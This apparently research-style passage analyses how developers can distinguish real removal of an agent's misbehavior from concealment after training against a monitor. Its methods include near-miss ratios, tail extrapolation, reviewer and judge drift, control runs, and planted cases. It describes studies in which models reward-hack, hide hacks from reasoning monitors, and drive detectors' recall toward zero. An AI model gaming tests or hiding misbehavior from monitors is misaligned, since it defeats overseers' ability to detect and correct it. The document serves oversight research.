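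On this view, honest improvement would either leave the ratio of near misses to flags unchanged or raise it. The ratio stays the same if training makes blatant and borderline acts rarer by the same factor. It rises if training removes the cheating but leaves the ambiguous acts, because flags then fall faster than near misses. A steep fall in the ratio therefore suggests that the agent has learned to avoid whatever raises the monitor's score.

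This argument may wrongly assume that an improved agent still acts ambiguously. The agent might have learned a clear rule, such as never to change or work around a test and to report any that looks wrong. An agent that follows this rule makes no borderline edits, so its near misses disappear without any concealment. Training against a monitor could plausibly teach such a rule, since leaving tests alone is a simple way to avoid the penalty.

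However, an agent that follows the rule can no longer pass a faulty test that only a wrong answer would satisfy. If near misses disappear but the agent passes such tests as often as before, this rule is not the explanation.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the cases that the monitor still flags, either. If the agent followed the rule everywhere, all the flags should be false alarms, and if it had learned what looks suspicious, it should have dropped the most suspicious behavior too. The remaining flags may come from kinds of task that neither lesson generalized to, but then it is unclear why those tasks produce no near misses.

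### Three ways to reach 200 flags

The table shows one set of scores from before training and three possible sets from afterwards. The monitor flags 200 transcripts in each of the three later sets.

| | Score 50 or more | 60 or more | 70 or more (flagged) | 80 or more | Near misses per flagged case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Even thinning | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 3 |
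| Empty band | 210 | 205 | 200 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Crowded band | 4,000 | 3,800 | 200 | 100 | 19 |

With even thinning, every count falls to a tenth of its old value, as would happen if removal affected all these transcripts equally. With the empty band, only 10 transcripts score between 50 and 69, compared with the 600 expected from the old ratio. With the crowded band, 3,600 of the 3,800 near misses score in the 60s.

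An unchanged ratio does not rule out concealment. Suppose that before training the counts kept halving every 10 points, so that 500 transcripts scored 90 or more. If training then lowered all these scores by 10 points, the four counts would be 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500. The ratio would still be 3, and the counts would be the same as if half the cases had gone away.

The ratio of near misses to flagged cases can rise without concealment, because many near misses are clean transcripts, which remain when the misbehavior stops. In the earlier example with 100,000 transcripts and bell-curve scores, we can count as near misses the transcripts that score between 2 standard deviations above the clean average and the threshold at 2.58. Before training, there were about 0.8 near misses per flagged case, and more than nine in ten near misses were clean. The ratio was 2.6 after removal and 3.0 after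 concealment, so most of the rise would have happened even if the model had stopped misbehaving.

### More near misses or fewer

Both the crowded band and the empty band can be signs of concealment because they follow from different penalties. A fixed penalty favors scores just under the cutoff, while a penalty that grows with the score should push misbehavior that the monitor misses well below the band.

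A developer therefore has to predict which of the two patterns will appear before looking at the scores. If either pattern counted as evidence of concealment, the developer could accuse almost any model whose scores had changed, including one that had learned a clear rule. The prediction should specify the penalty, the band, the direction of the change and the control run that supplies the normal ratio. Developers who don't know what kind of pressure the monitor put on training have no basis for a prediction, and should treat either pattern as weak evidence.

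The timing of the check also matters. Suppose the scores of misbehaving transcripts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and a growing penalty lowers their average from 80 to 60 and then to 40. The share of these transcripts scoring from 50 to 69 rises from 16% to 68%, then falls back to 16%. A developer would therefore see many near misses halfway through and far fewer later.

However, the ratio would rise throughout this example, from about 0.2 to more than 100, because the share the monitor flags falls from 84% to 0.1%. A steady decline in all the scores therefore cannot produce the empty band in the table. The band empties only if scores in the middle disappear while some high ones stay. This might happen if the change is all or nothing, for example if the agent's reasoning either mentions a shortcut plainly or leaves it out.

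Zhou and Tao's runs with the five-cut monitor suggest that an empty band can prove little under a growing penalty. The runs' average scores were so close to zero that at most about 4% of attempts can have scored 0.5 or higher. Any band above 0.5 was therefore almost empty, regardless of how much the model hacked.

### Extending the tail

Another method uses the shape of the scores below the threshold to predict how many should lie above it. Before training, the count in the table halves with every 10 points, so the logarithm of the count falls in a straight line:

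log N(s) = a − b·s

The developer fits the line to the counts at 50 and 60 and extends it to 70. This is the same as calculating N(60)²/N(50).

| | Flags predicted from the scores below 70 | Flags observed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Even thinning | 200 | 200 |
| Empty band | 200 | 200 |
| Crowded band | 3,610 | 200 |

The crowded band stands out immediately because 3,410 of the expected flags are missing. Tests for an excess below a cutoff would find it too. The empty band passes because the line through 210 and 205 is nearly flat and reaches 200 at the threshold. At a score of 80, the same line predicts 195 transcripts, but there are only 100. That mismatch concerns the spread of the flagged cases and doesn't show what happened to the 7,790 transcripts that no longer score 50 or more. The near-miss ratio detects the empty band only because the developer compares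 it with the old ratio of 3.

Even a large amount of concealment can go undetected if it leaves no sharp edge in the scores. In the bell-curve example, where training lowers all the misbehaving scores equally, a line fitted at the bottom and the middle of the band predicts about 717 flags after concealment. The monitor raises 679, and chance could easily produce that difference.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each query, they measured the probability p that a model would produce a particular harmful output and converted it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a high threshold is roughly linear in that threshold. They fitted a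 line to the ten highest scores from a test of 100 to 1,000 queries and extended it to sets of up to 90,000.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all the test sizes, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A bell curve fitted to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fitted to the tail. This is decent evidence that the tail predicts rare cases better than the bulk of the scores, although a forecast from ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test.

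Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a developer's instructions would lead a model to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that gave it more power. The line was off by a factor of about 11, and the bell curve by a factor of more than 10,000.

Their method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They suggest using it to monitor a deployed model, but training against a monitor deliberately changes the score distribution. A developer looking for concealment would also have to fit the line below the threshold. The ten highest scores in the crowded-band case are all 80 or more, where the counts still fall at the usual rate, so a line fitted to them would show nothing unusual.

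A developer who can measure the tail directly doesn't need to extrapolate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient way to do this. Rare outputs matter because a model can seem safe in a single test. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it picked the most probable word at each step. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

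To avoid drawing so many, they altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They drew k answers from it and corrected for the difference:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) · Σ h(x)·p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. The value h(x) is 1 if another language model, acting as judge, classifies the answer as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results.

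Neither team tested for concealment. Any harmful answer that the judge misses has h(x) = 0 in the formula, so it adds nothing to the estimate, however many answers the researchers draw. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could get past the judge this way.

### When fewer reports meant less reporting

Many industries count near misses, but they usually depend on people to report them. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) points out that when near-miss reports increase at a hospital, its managers do not know if patients are in more danger or if staff are reporting a larger share of events. A decrease could likewise mean that patients are safer or that staff are reporting a smaller share.

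In air traffic control, an operational error usually means that a controller let aircraft come too close together. Between January 1 and June 24, 2004, the approach control facility at Dallas/Fort Worth reported 2 operational errors. On June 25, the manager ordered staff to check the recorded radar and voice data whenever they suspected an error. By the end of December, they had confirmed 36 errors.

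The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) traced the low numbers to a local policy under which supervisors asked the controller whether the aircraft had stayed far enough apart and closed the case if the answer was yes. Investigators replayed the data for 15 cases that the facility had dismissed in May and June 2004 and found that 5 were real errors. They concluded that a scheme giving controllers time off after 90 days without an error, which a whistleblower had blamed, was not a significant cause. The scheme had ended after a year and had granted time off once.

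The checks did not end the problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) found that managers now reviewed the data but had wrongly classified 62 events as pilots' mistakes or as no event at all. From March to mid-July 2007, 25% of the losses of separation that the facility blamed on pilots were controllers' errors, compared with 3% at similar facilities. The investigators thought the misclassification was intentional but could not establish a motive. The practice seems to have been local, since the 2009 audit found only 3 misclassified events among 372 from other facilities.

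A penalty can also reduce reporting directly. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which a Boeing 767 abandoned its takeoff because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Controllers' incident reports then fell by 50%, according to the European air traffic agency, cited by Moxon in *Flight International*. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic service, says that reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002. Dutch law now largely protects people who report unintentional mistakes.

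On the British railways, a ratio revealed the missing reports. In April 2010, the regulator noticed that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, and its contractors were reporting about one lost-time injury for every major injury, when at least two would usually be expected. A lost-time injury keeps someone off work for more than three days, while a major injury is one such as a broken bone or an amputation. The *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries had gone unreported over five years. Network Rail's directors had believed that the accident rate was falling because of better equipment and working practices. After the problem came to light, the ratio rose to 2.7 lost-time injuries for every major one.

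These were injuries, not near misses, but the reasoning is the same as for the near-miss ratio. It worked for injuries because major ones are hard to hide, so their number was a fairly reliable guide to how many milder ones to expect. (RSSB did find that a few major injuries had also gone unreported, mostly because they were misclassified.) A developer who divides near misses by flagged cases has no such reliable number, because both counts come from the monitor the model trained against, and training penalizes flagged cases most heavily.

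## Flagged cases becoming subtler

A developer can also compare the flagged cases with those from earlier in training. Suppose most of a coding agent's early flags were for openly disabling tests. After training against the monitor, there are fewer flags, and the remaining cases are harder to judge. For example, the agent changed a test for a reason that could be genuine, or took a shortcut that its instructions did not clearly forbid. The developer might reasonably suspect that the agent has learned to cheat more discreetly.

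Flagged cases may seem subtler for any of three reasons. One is substitution, in which subtle acts replace overt ones, and only in this case has any misbehavior become harder to catch. Another is selection, in which training removes the acts that the monitor catches most easily and leaves the subtle ones behind. Reviewers' standards may also drift, so that they begin to count cases they would once have passed as clean.

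### Measuring subtlety

The monitor's score is a poor measure of subtlety, since a low score may only reflect a weakness in the monitor. In one run of the July 2026 experiment, hacks that scored near zero on the weaker monitors scored high on the stronger one.

One alternative is a fixed rubric. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, use a policy that assigns each user request a category and a severity level, then combines the two into a verdict. A neutral statement that women have historically faced discrimination falls under "violence and hate" but has low severity, so it counts as safe. A rubric for subtlety needs its own grades, because even serious sabotage can be hard to spot. The most overt grade might cover acts that plainly break an instruction, the next might cover those that break one but have a plausible excuse, and the subtlest might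 cover cases in which no single step looks wrong.

Reviewers can also record how much evidence they need before they are sure. They might look first at the final output, then at the actions, then at the reasoning, and finally at an outside check such as hidden tests. The result depends on which parts of the record they see. A reviewer who read only the reasoning of the penalized agent in OpenAI's March 2025 experiment would have graded crude cheating as subtle.

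The third measure is agreement among reviewers who don't know which stage of training a transcript comes from. If all five members of a panel call a transcript misbehavior, it counts as overt, and if only three do, it counts as subtle. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, use a similar idea to find ambiguous cases. They use 1,476 agent transcripts that people had labeled once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one, and treat a case as ambiguous if the two labels differ, which happens in about 10% of cases. But odd, innocent behavior also divides reviewers, so a split vote may mean subtle misbehavior or none.

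### Selection, substitution and drift in numbers

Suppose a batch of 100,000 transcripts contains 1,000 overt and 1,000 subtle cases, and reviewers find all of them. Training then removes 95% of the overt cases and 50% of the subtle ones. The next 100,000 transcripts contain 50 overt and 500 subtle cases, so the share of subtle cases has risen from 50% to 91%, even though both kinds have become rarer.

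The change in the ratio of subtle to overt cases depends only on how much of each kind survives:

new ratio = old ratio × (share of subtle cases left / share of overt cases left) = 1 × 0.50/0.05 = 10

The share of subtle cases therefore rises whenever training removes overt cases faster than subtle ones, as a penalty probably will at first. If the monitor flags 96% of overt cases and 50% of subtle ones, an agent that cheats openly gets the penalty almost twice as often as one that cheats subtly.

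Substitution and reviewer drift can produce the same share of subtle cases. With substitution, the agent might replace many overt acts with subtle ones, and reviewers would find 150 overt and 1,500 subtle cases. With drift, training might remove 95% of both kinds and leave 50 of each, while reviewers start counting another 450 odd but clean transcripts as subtle misbehavior.

| | Overt cases found | Subtle cases found | Subtle share | Subtle cases per 1,000 transcripts |
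|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 10 |
| Selection | 50 | 500 | 91% | 5 |
| Substitution | 150 | 1,500 | 91% | 15 |
| Reviewer drift | 50 | 500 | 91% | 5 |

The number of subtle cases per transcript (last column) is much more informative than the share of flagged cases that are subtle. Selection alone can't raise this number, so a rise suggests that the agent is doing something new. Developers who report that most flags are now subtle should also report this number.

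A falling rate does not rule out substitution, though. Suppose training removes 800 of the 1,000 subtle cases, and 300 formerly overt cases become subtle. Reviewers would find 500 subtle cases, the same number as with selection alone. The rate can show substitution only when more cases become subtle than training removes from the subtle group.

A rising rate may also mean only that reviewers have become better at finding subtle cases. If there were 2,000 such cases both before and after training, and the share found rose from 50% to 75%, the count would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. This could easily happen unintentionally, because when overt cases become rare, reviewers have more time for each remaining flag and may notice things they used to miss. Re-scoring old and new transcripts with one frozen monitor would rule out a change in the monitor, but not a change in the reviewers.

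### Lower recall without better hiding

Selection also makes it harder to define concealment as a fall in recall. An example is the monitor that flags 96% of overt cases and 50% of subtle ones, assuming these rates never change.

| | Before training | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Overt cases flagged | 960 of 1,000 | 48 of 50 |
| Subtle cases flagged | 500 of 1,000 | 250 of 500 |
| Overall recall | 73% | 54% |
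| Cases missed | 540 | 252 |

Overall recall falls from 73% to 54% because the remaining cases are a harder mix, although the monitor is as good as before at catching each kind. If recall had stayed at 73%, the monitor would have flagged about 400 of the 550 remaining cases, so roughly nine tenths of the drop from 1,460 correct flags to 298 comes from the removal of cases.

A developer who measured only overall recall might conclude that the agent had learned to hide its misbehavior. Measuring recall separately for each grade avoids this mistake. If recall on subtle cases also fell, from 50% to 20% for example, selection between overt and subtle cases could not explain it. (There could still be selection within a grade, since some subtle cases are harder to catch than others.)

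### When bad examples become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on how people's standards change as the things they are looking for become rare. Participants sorted hundreds of items into two categories while the researchers changed how common one category was.

In the experiment most like reviewing transcripts, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board. Each read 240 short proposals for studies on human volunteers and approved or rejected them. The researchers had already sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using average scores from several hundred online raters on a scale of 1 to 7. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the unethical share was a third for the first 96 proposals, then fell in steps to about 4%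 for the last 72.

From the first 48 decisions to the last 48, students who saw fewer unethical proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, while those in the stable group did not. The estimated difference between the groups was about five standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same thing happened with faces. Forty-eight students saw 800 computer-generated faces, on a scale from unthreatening to threatening, and decided whether each person was a threat. In one group, the share of faces from the threatening half of the scale fell from 50% to 6%. That group began to see a threat in faces from the middle of the scale it had earlier considered harmless.

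Warnings and incentives did not prevent the drift in a simpler version with dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call more of the purple ones blue, even when the researchers had told them that blue dots would become less common. In another version, the researchers asked participants to keep their answers consistent and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent, but participants' standards still shifted. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

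This last result complicates comparisons with a control run. If one team reviews a control run full of open cheating and another reviews the penalized run, the first may become more lenient and the second stricter. The penalized run would then seem to contain more subtle misbehavior than it does. The developer can avoid this by mixing transcripts from both runs and hiding which run each came from.

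Reviewers of AI transcripts see many borderline cases that they could reinterpret as misbehavior. In the earlier removal example, 499 of the 679 remaining flags were false alarms. Suppose half of the 180 real cases were subtle, the same share as before training. If reviewers began counting a fifth of the false alarms as subtle misbehavior, they would add about 100 cases to the 90 real subtle ones. The subtle share would rise from 50% to 68% with no change in the kind of misbehavior.

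How much of this would happen in practice is uncertain. The participants were students who saw each face for only half a second and judged it quickly, without a detailed rubric. A professional reviewer with written criteria might drift less. But the experiments show that asking people to be consistent is not enough to prevent drift.

### The effect of feedback

Other research had found the opposite. In searches of simulated airport X-rays for weapons, for example, people missed a much larger share of them when weapons became rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explained the difference. They repeated the blue and purple dot experiment online and analyzed the answers of 51 people. Each person did 600 trials with feedback on whether each answer was right and 600 without. In both conditions,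 half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the color range, but only 10% of the remaining 400 did.

When blue dots became rare, people called more of the in-between dots blue if they got no feedback, as in the original experiments, and fewer if they did. Only the point at which they switched from "not blue" to "blue" moved, while their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed.

Lyu and colleagues think that people pay attention to different information depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they notice that they are saying "blue" less often and may compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious. An experiment with bumpy and rounded shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback trials first did not widen the category in the later trials without feedback. They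 seem to have kept their cautious standard.

Both errors are possible when people review monitor flags. Reviewers who never find out whether they were right may see more and more subtle misbehavior, while those who keep hearing that their suspicions were unfounded may start to miss it, making subtle cases seem to disappear. Feedback also requires someone to decide the right answer, which the researchers did for the dots by splitting the color range in the middle. For subtle misbehavior, the feedback would have to come from hidden tests or from other reviewers, whose standards may also have drifted.

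### Could language-model judges drift?

Many developers use language models in place of human reviewers. If a frozen model reads each transcript alone, with the same instructions every time, it has no record of earlier cases to show that misbehavior has become rare, so the kind of drift that Levari and colleagues found should not occur. It could still arise when the model reads several transcripts together, or when its instructions mention how common misbehavior is. Developers may also change the instructions.

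Reading items together affects verdicts. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had language models grade the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25. Moving an item to a new batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions with five small models, and 6% to 15% with four larger ones, when the task was spotting harmful comments or grading short answers. AUROC was almost the same as when the models graded each item alone, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably have missed the changes. Only about 3% to 4% of decisions changed on the easier task of giving reviews star ratings. The larger effect on harder tasks is a concern for subtle cases, which are the most difficult to judge. However, random batches contain about the same share of harmful comments on average, so the result does not show whether a judge becomes stricter when harm becomes rare.

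Li and Ding (2026) come closer to this question in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*. They gave three language models the same 30 research proposals in 200 different orders, and each model accepted or rejected the proposals one after another within a single prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. Some of this gap is expected, because once a model has accepted a good proposal, the remaining ones are slightly worse on average. But all three judges were still more likely to accept a proposal after a rejection when Li and Ding used a statistical model to account for each proposal's quality.

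If monitors behave this way, they would drift in the same direction as people. As misbehavior became rare, nearly every transcript would follow a clean one, and the judge would be slightly more likely to flag it. The effect would probably be small. Taken at face value, Gemini's gap implies that acceptance would fall by about 3 percentage points if the share of rejections among the preceding verdicts dropped from 50% to 6%. This is an extrapolation, because Li and Ding did not vary how many bad proposals the judges saw.

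The type of model also seems to matter. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judging several criteria in one prompt with judging each separately. A 3-billion-parameter model was more likely to judge that a response met the criteria when they were in one prompt, while a 20-billion-parameter model's judgments changed much less.

Telling a model how common something is has a different effect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked small open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and stated in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated. By Bayes' rule, this should change the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

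ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

For a text with no clues about its origin, the probability of "AI" would go from 20% to 80%. Models not yet trained as assistants shifted too little, with changes of 0.18 to 1.40 in log-odds. After that training, five of the six models shifted too much, with changes of 3.67 to 10.93. If these shifts were centered on 50%, the largest would take a text without clues from 0.4% to 99.6%. The size of the shift also depended on how the sentence was worded.

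A judge told that misbehavior was now rare would thus probably flag fewer borderline cases, the opposite of the drift in people who got no feedback. That one sentence in the prompt would make subtle cases seem to disappear. But the models in this experiment only read a stated rate and did not see one kind of text become rare, and their task had nothing to do with misbehavior.

A direct test would place the same borderline transcripts in batches with many overt cases and in batches with few, then check whether the judge's verdicts on the borderline ones change. A brief search found no such test with language-model judges.

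### Changes in the judge's instructions

Developers often revise a judge's instructions during a long project, which can also change what counts as a subtle case. Weng and colleagues tested four small commercial models as judges of whether agents had behaved safely. When a policy became more lenient, for example by covering only "clear and significant violations" instead of any violation, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. A developer who made this change during training would see subtle cases disappear, while making the policy stricter would cause more of them to be flagged.

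Rewording a policy also changed some verdicts, even though three people checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning. After subtracting the changes that occurred when they reran the same prompt, the researchers found that rewording changed 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts on average, depending on the judge, although the lowest figure could be due to chance. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 6% to 9% of verdicts for three of the judges. For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did.

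These percentages are probably higher than a developer would see, because ambiguous cases made up half of the researchers' main sample but only about 10% of the collection it came from. But a much smaller effect would still matter, because monitors read so many clean transcripts. If a new wording led a judge to flag just 1% of 98,000 clean transcripts, it would add 980 flags, more than the 679 the monitor raised after training in the earlier example.

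Alloula and colleagues found judges' verdicts much harder to change. They gave 13 models two altered definitions of safety. One reversed the rules for certain topics, and the other made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe. On a set of requests in four languages, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although following the new definitions would have changed more than 15%. The models were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, which suggests that they mostly applied a definition learned in training. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every reference to safety, the models followed the new definitions more than twice as well.

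The two studies may have reached different results because Weng and colleagues used many ambiguous cases, where the judge's verdict is easier to change, while Alloula and colleagues used definitions that conflicted with what the models had probably learned. Neither study varied how common unsafe cases were. Both results give a developer who tracks subtle cases over time a reason to keep the instructions fixed. A revised rubric may change the count of subtle cases even if the agent's behavior does not change, and a rubric written to catch subtler acts may have little effect on what the judge flags.

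## Checks that separate the explanations

Keeping the judge's instructions fixed rules out one innocent reason for a change in the flags. The developer can also check whether ordinary training changed the model's style, someone replaced the monitor, or the mix of tasks shifted. If none of these explains the change, the remaining explanations are that the misbehavior was removed or that the model is concealing it. To tell these apart, the developer needs either a current measurement of the monitor's recall or a count of misbehavior that doesn't come from the monitor.

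### Control runs

A control run repeats the same training without the monitor's penalty to rule out other causes of a change. Without one, a developer can easily blame the penalty for a change it did not cause. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), nothing in the training rewarded concealment, yet the written reasoning failed to reveal about 30% of the hacks by two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. A reasoning monitor would have had low recall on these models even if nobody had trained against it.

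Another kind of control run keeps the tasks but closes the loophole. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems in which it could overwrite its own tests. They compared the monitored runs with both unmonitored runs and runs in which overwriting the tests was impossible. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also trained control models in a copy of its environment with every known loophole patched. Runs with the loopholes closed are useful for measuring the false-positive rate, because their transcripts have the style of a trained model but cannot contain the known cheats.

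Wong and colleagues did ten runs for each condition, and their results show how misleading a single control run could be. Hacking took over in all the unmonitored runs on their standard, hard problems, but in only 60% of those on an easier set. If a developer did one penalized run and one control run on the easier problems, and only the control run ended in hacking, the difference could well be luck, since hacking did not take over in four of the ten runs without a penalty.

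Even with many runs, the comparison shows only that the penalty caused the change. Removal and concealment are both things a penalty can cause.

### A frozen monitor and a fixed set of tasks

Scoring old and new transcripts with one frozen monitor rules out a change in the monitor as the cause of a shift in scores. Freezing a probe's weights is not enough, because the probe reads activations from the model in training, and these can change even for identical text. Wong and colleagues separated changes in the text from changes in the activations by computing each score twice, once from the trained model's activations and once from those of the original model reading the same text. Any difference between the two scores must come from a change inside the model. In their runs with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe misjudged even on the original model's activations.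 The internal change came later, when hacking was already dominant. A check at the end of training would have shown both effects but not their order.

The tasks need to stay the same too, because a few of them can account for most of the misbehavior. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by the open model Qwen3-8B at competitive programming problems. In one part of its test set, with 190 problems, the model could edit the visible tests. It successfully exploited them 333 times, and 80% of those cases came from three problems. If a developer happened to drop those three problems between two measurements, successful exploits would fall by 80% with no change in the model.

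But two models can get identical tasks and cheat on different ones. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of principles, then trained them in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Monitors flagged a smaller share of these models' hacks than of the hacks by a gpt-oss-20b without the principles. The gap came mostly from which tasks the models cheated on, rather than how discreetly they cheated, since cheating is harder to spot on some tasks than on others. Most of it disappeared when the researchers looked only at the 70 tasks on which every model hacked. A developer who compares a monitor's recall before and after training should therefore include only the tasks on which the model cheated both times.

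A model's incentive to hack a fixed task also changes as the model gets better at programming. It can earn more reward honestly, and Wong and colleagues' results on easier problems suggest that it will then hack less. This would be genuine removal, but the penalty wouldn't have caused it. A control run without the penalty helps identify this effect, provided that the model's skill improves about as much in that run.

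### Correcting the flag rate

With the monitor and the tasks fixed, a developer who knows the monitor's current error rates can work out the prevalence from the flag rate. Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence in the earlier formula for the flag rate gives

flag rate = false-positive rate + prevalence × (recall − false-positive rate)

and so

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

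The numerator subtracts the false alarms expected if nothing were wrong, and the denominator scales the rest up to allow for missed cases. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In the example of 100,000 transcripts, the flag rate after training was 0.679% and the false-positive rate 0.5%. The answer depends on the recall:

- If recall is still 90%, prevalence is 0.179% / 89.5% = 0.2%.
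- If recall has fallen to 9.45%, prevalence is 0.179% / 8.95% = 2%.

These are the removal and concealment cases.

When misbehavior is rare, small errors in the false-positive rate also change the estimate a lot. A true false-positive rate of 0.6% would lower the first estimate from 0.2% to 0.09%, and a rate of 0.4% would raise it to 0.31%. A developer who measured the rate on 10,000 clean transcripts would expect about 50 false alarms, give or take 7, so the measured rate would be uncertain by about 0.07 percentage points.

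The correction also fails if the monitor is bad enough. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test in which a language model tried to detect reward hacking from the transcript and the reported result, without the grader's records. The model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs. Because its recall of 35% is lower than its false positive rate, the correction's denominator is negative, and every additional flag would lower the estimated prevalence. The sample was small, but on these figures a flag from this monitor would, if anything, be weak evidence that the run was clean.

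### Planted cases

To measure recall, the developer needs transcripts known to contain misbehavior, and can create some by inserting misbehavior into existing transcripts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) did this for agents that carry out research projects. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types, so the researchers listed types of hack and inserted examples into the agents' transcripts. Two language models checked that each insertion was a hack and that the later steps were consistent with it, and people then audited the transcripts. The final collection has 128 transcripts with planted hacks and 41 with natural ones.

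Because the researchers planted the misbehavior, they know exactly where it is, which is useful in transcripts this long. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack.

A developer could mix 200 planted transcripts into a new batch and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 180, recall on them is 90%, with a margin of about 2 percentage points. If it flags 19, recall is 9.5% with a similar margin, and the corrected prevalence is between about 1.6% and 2.6%.

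The main objection is that the monitor's recall may differ between planted cases and the model's own. Suppose the developer plants hacks of the kind the model produced before training, and the monitor flags 90% of them but only 9.45% of the hacks the model produces now. The corrected prevalence would then be 0.2% when the true prevalence is 2%, and planting more cases would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

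Reusing whole transcripts from before training doesn't help, because a frozen monitor will give them the same scores as before. Inserting old hacks into new transcripts is slightly better because it can show whether the model's new style makes the same act harder to notice.

### How far apart are planted and natural cases?

In an extreme example, Jiang and colleagues penalized Qwen3-8B using a simple detector based on which words and word pairs appeared in the code. The detector's AUROC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, when it gave 339 of 344 shortcuts a score below 0.5. By then, cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. A developer who measured recall on the labeled examples from before training would have found nothing wrong. Another detector, which was based on the model's activations and was not used in that training run, flagged 96% of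 the shortcuts.

In a less extreme case, Wong and colleagues trained a model to write short biographies with a reward that favored detail, and the model learned to invent facts. Their probe caught 68% of the bad examples in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became dominant. If the false-positive rate stayed at the intended 5%, a developer who assumed the probe still caught 68% would estimate only (30 − 5)/(68 − 5), or 40%, of the true prevalence. The penalty may not have caused the gap, because the examples used to build the probe came from other sources and may never have resembled what this model would do.

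High accuracy before training also doesn't guarantee high accuracy during training. Wong and colleagues tested four language models as judges, and all four were about equally accurate on a fixed set of examples. During training, the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy, a difference nobody could have predicted from the results on the fixed set.

A change in context alone can make a classifier perform badly. For *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) prompted language models to produce ten kinds of manipulative answers, such as covert advertising, so that the correct labels would be known. Simple classifiers did very badly on several kinds when the same manipulation appeared in a context they had not been trained on. The researchers deliberately made the manipulation overt, and they regard their results as a best case for detection.

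However, there is some evidence that cases elicited by instructions can be a fair guide to spontaneous ones. Most of Jiang and colleagues' transcripts come from a model told to pass the visible tests "by any means necessary." The researchers took a version of the task with read-only tests, removed this wording and a sentence that permitted hardcoded answers, and collected 4,000 new attempts. Shortcuts fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%, or 37 cases. Six detectors built on the earlier transcripts still caught 70% to 87% of the 37 and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest attempts. But nobody had trained the model against these detectors, and 37 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

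EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, is more skeptical in *Investigating reward hacking*. The group had found that telling models to look for exploits could make them cheat, but judged this too unlike real training to be a good basis for study.

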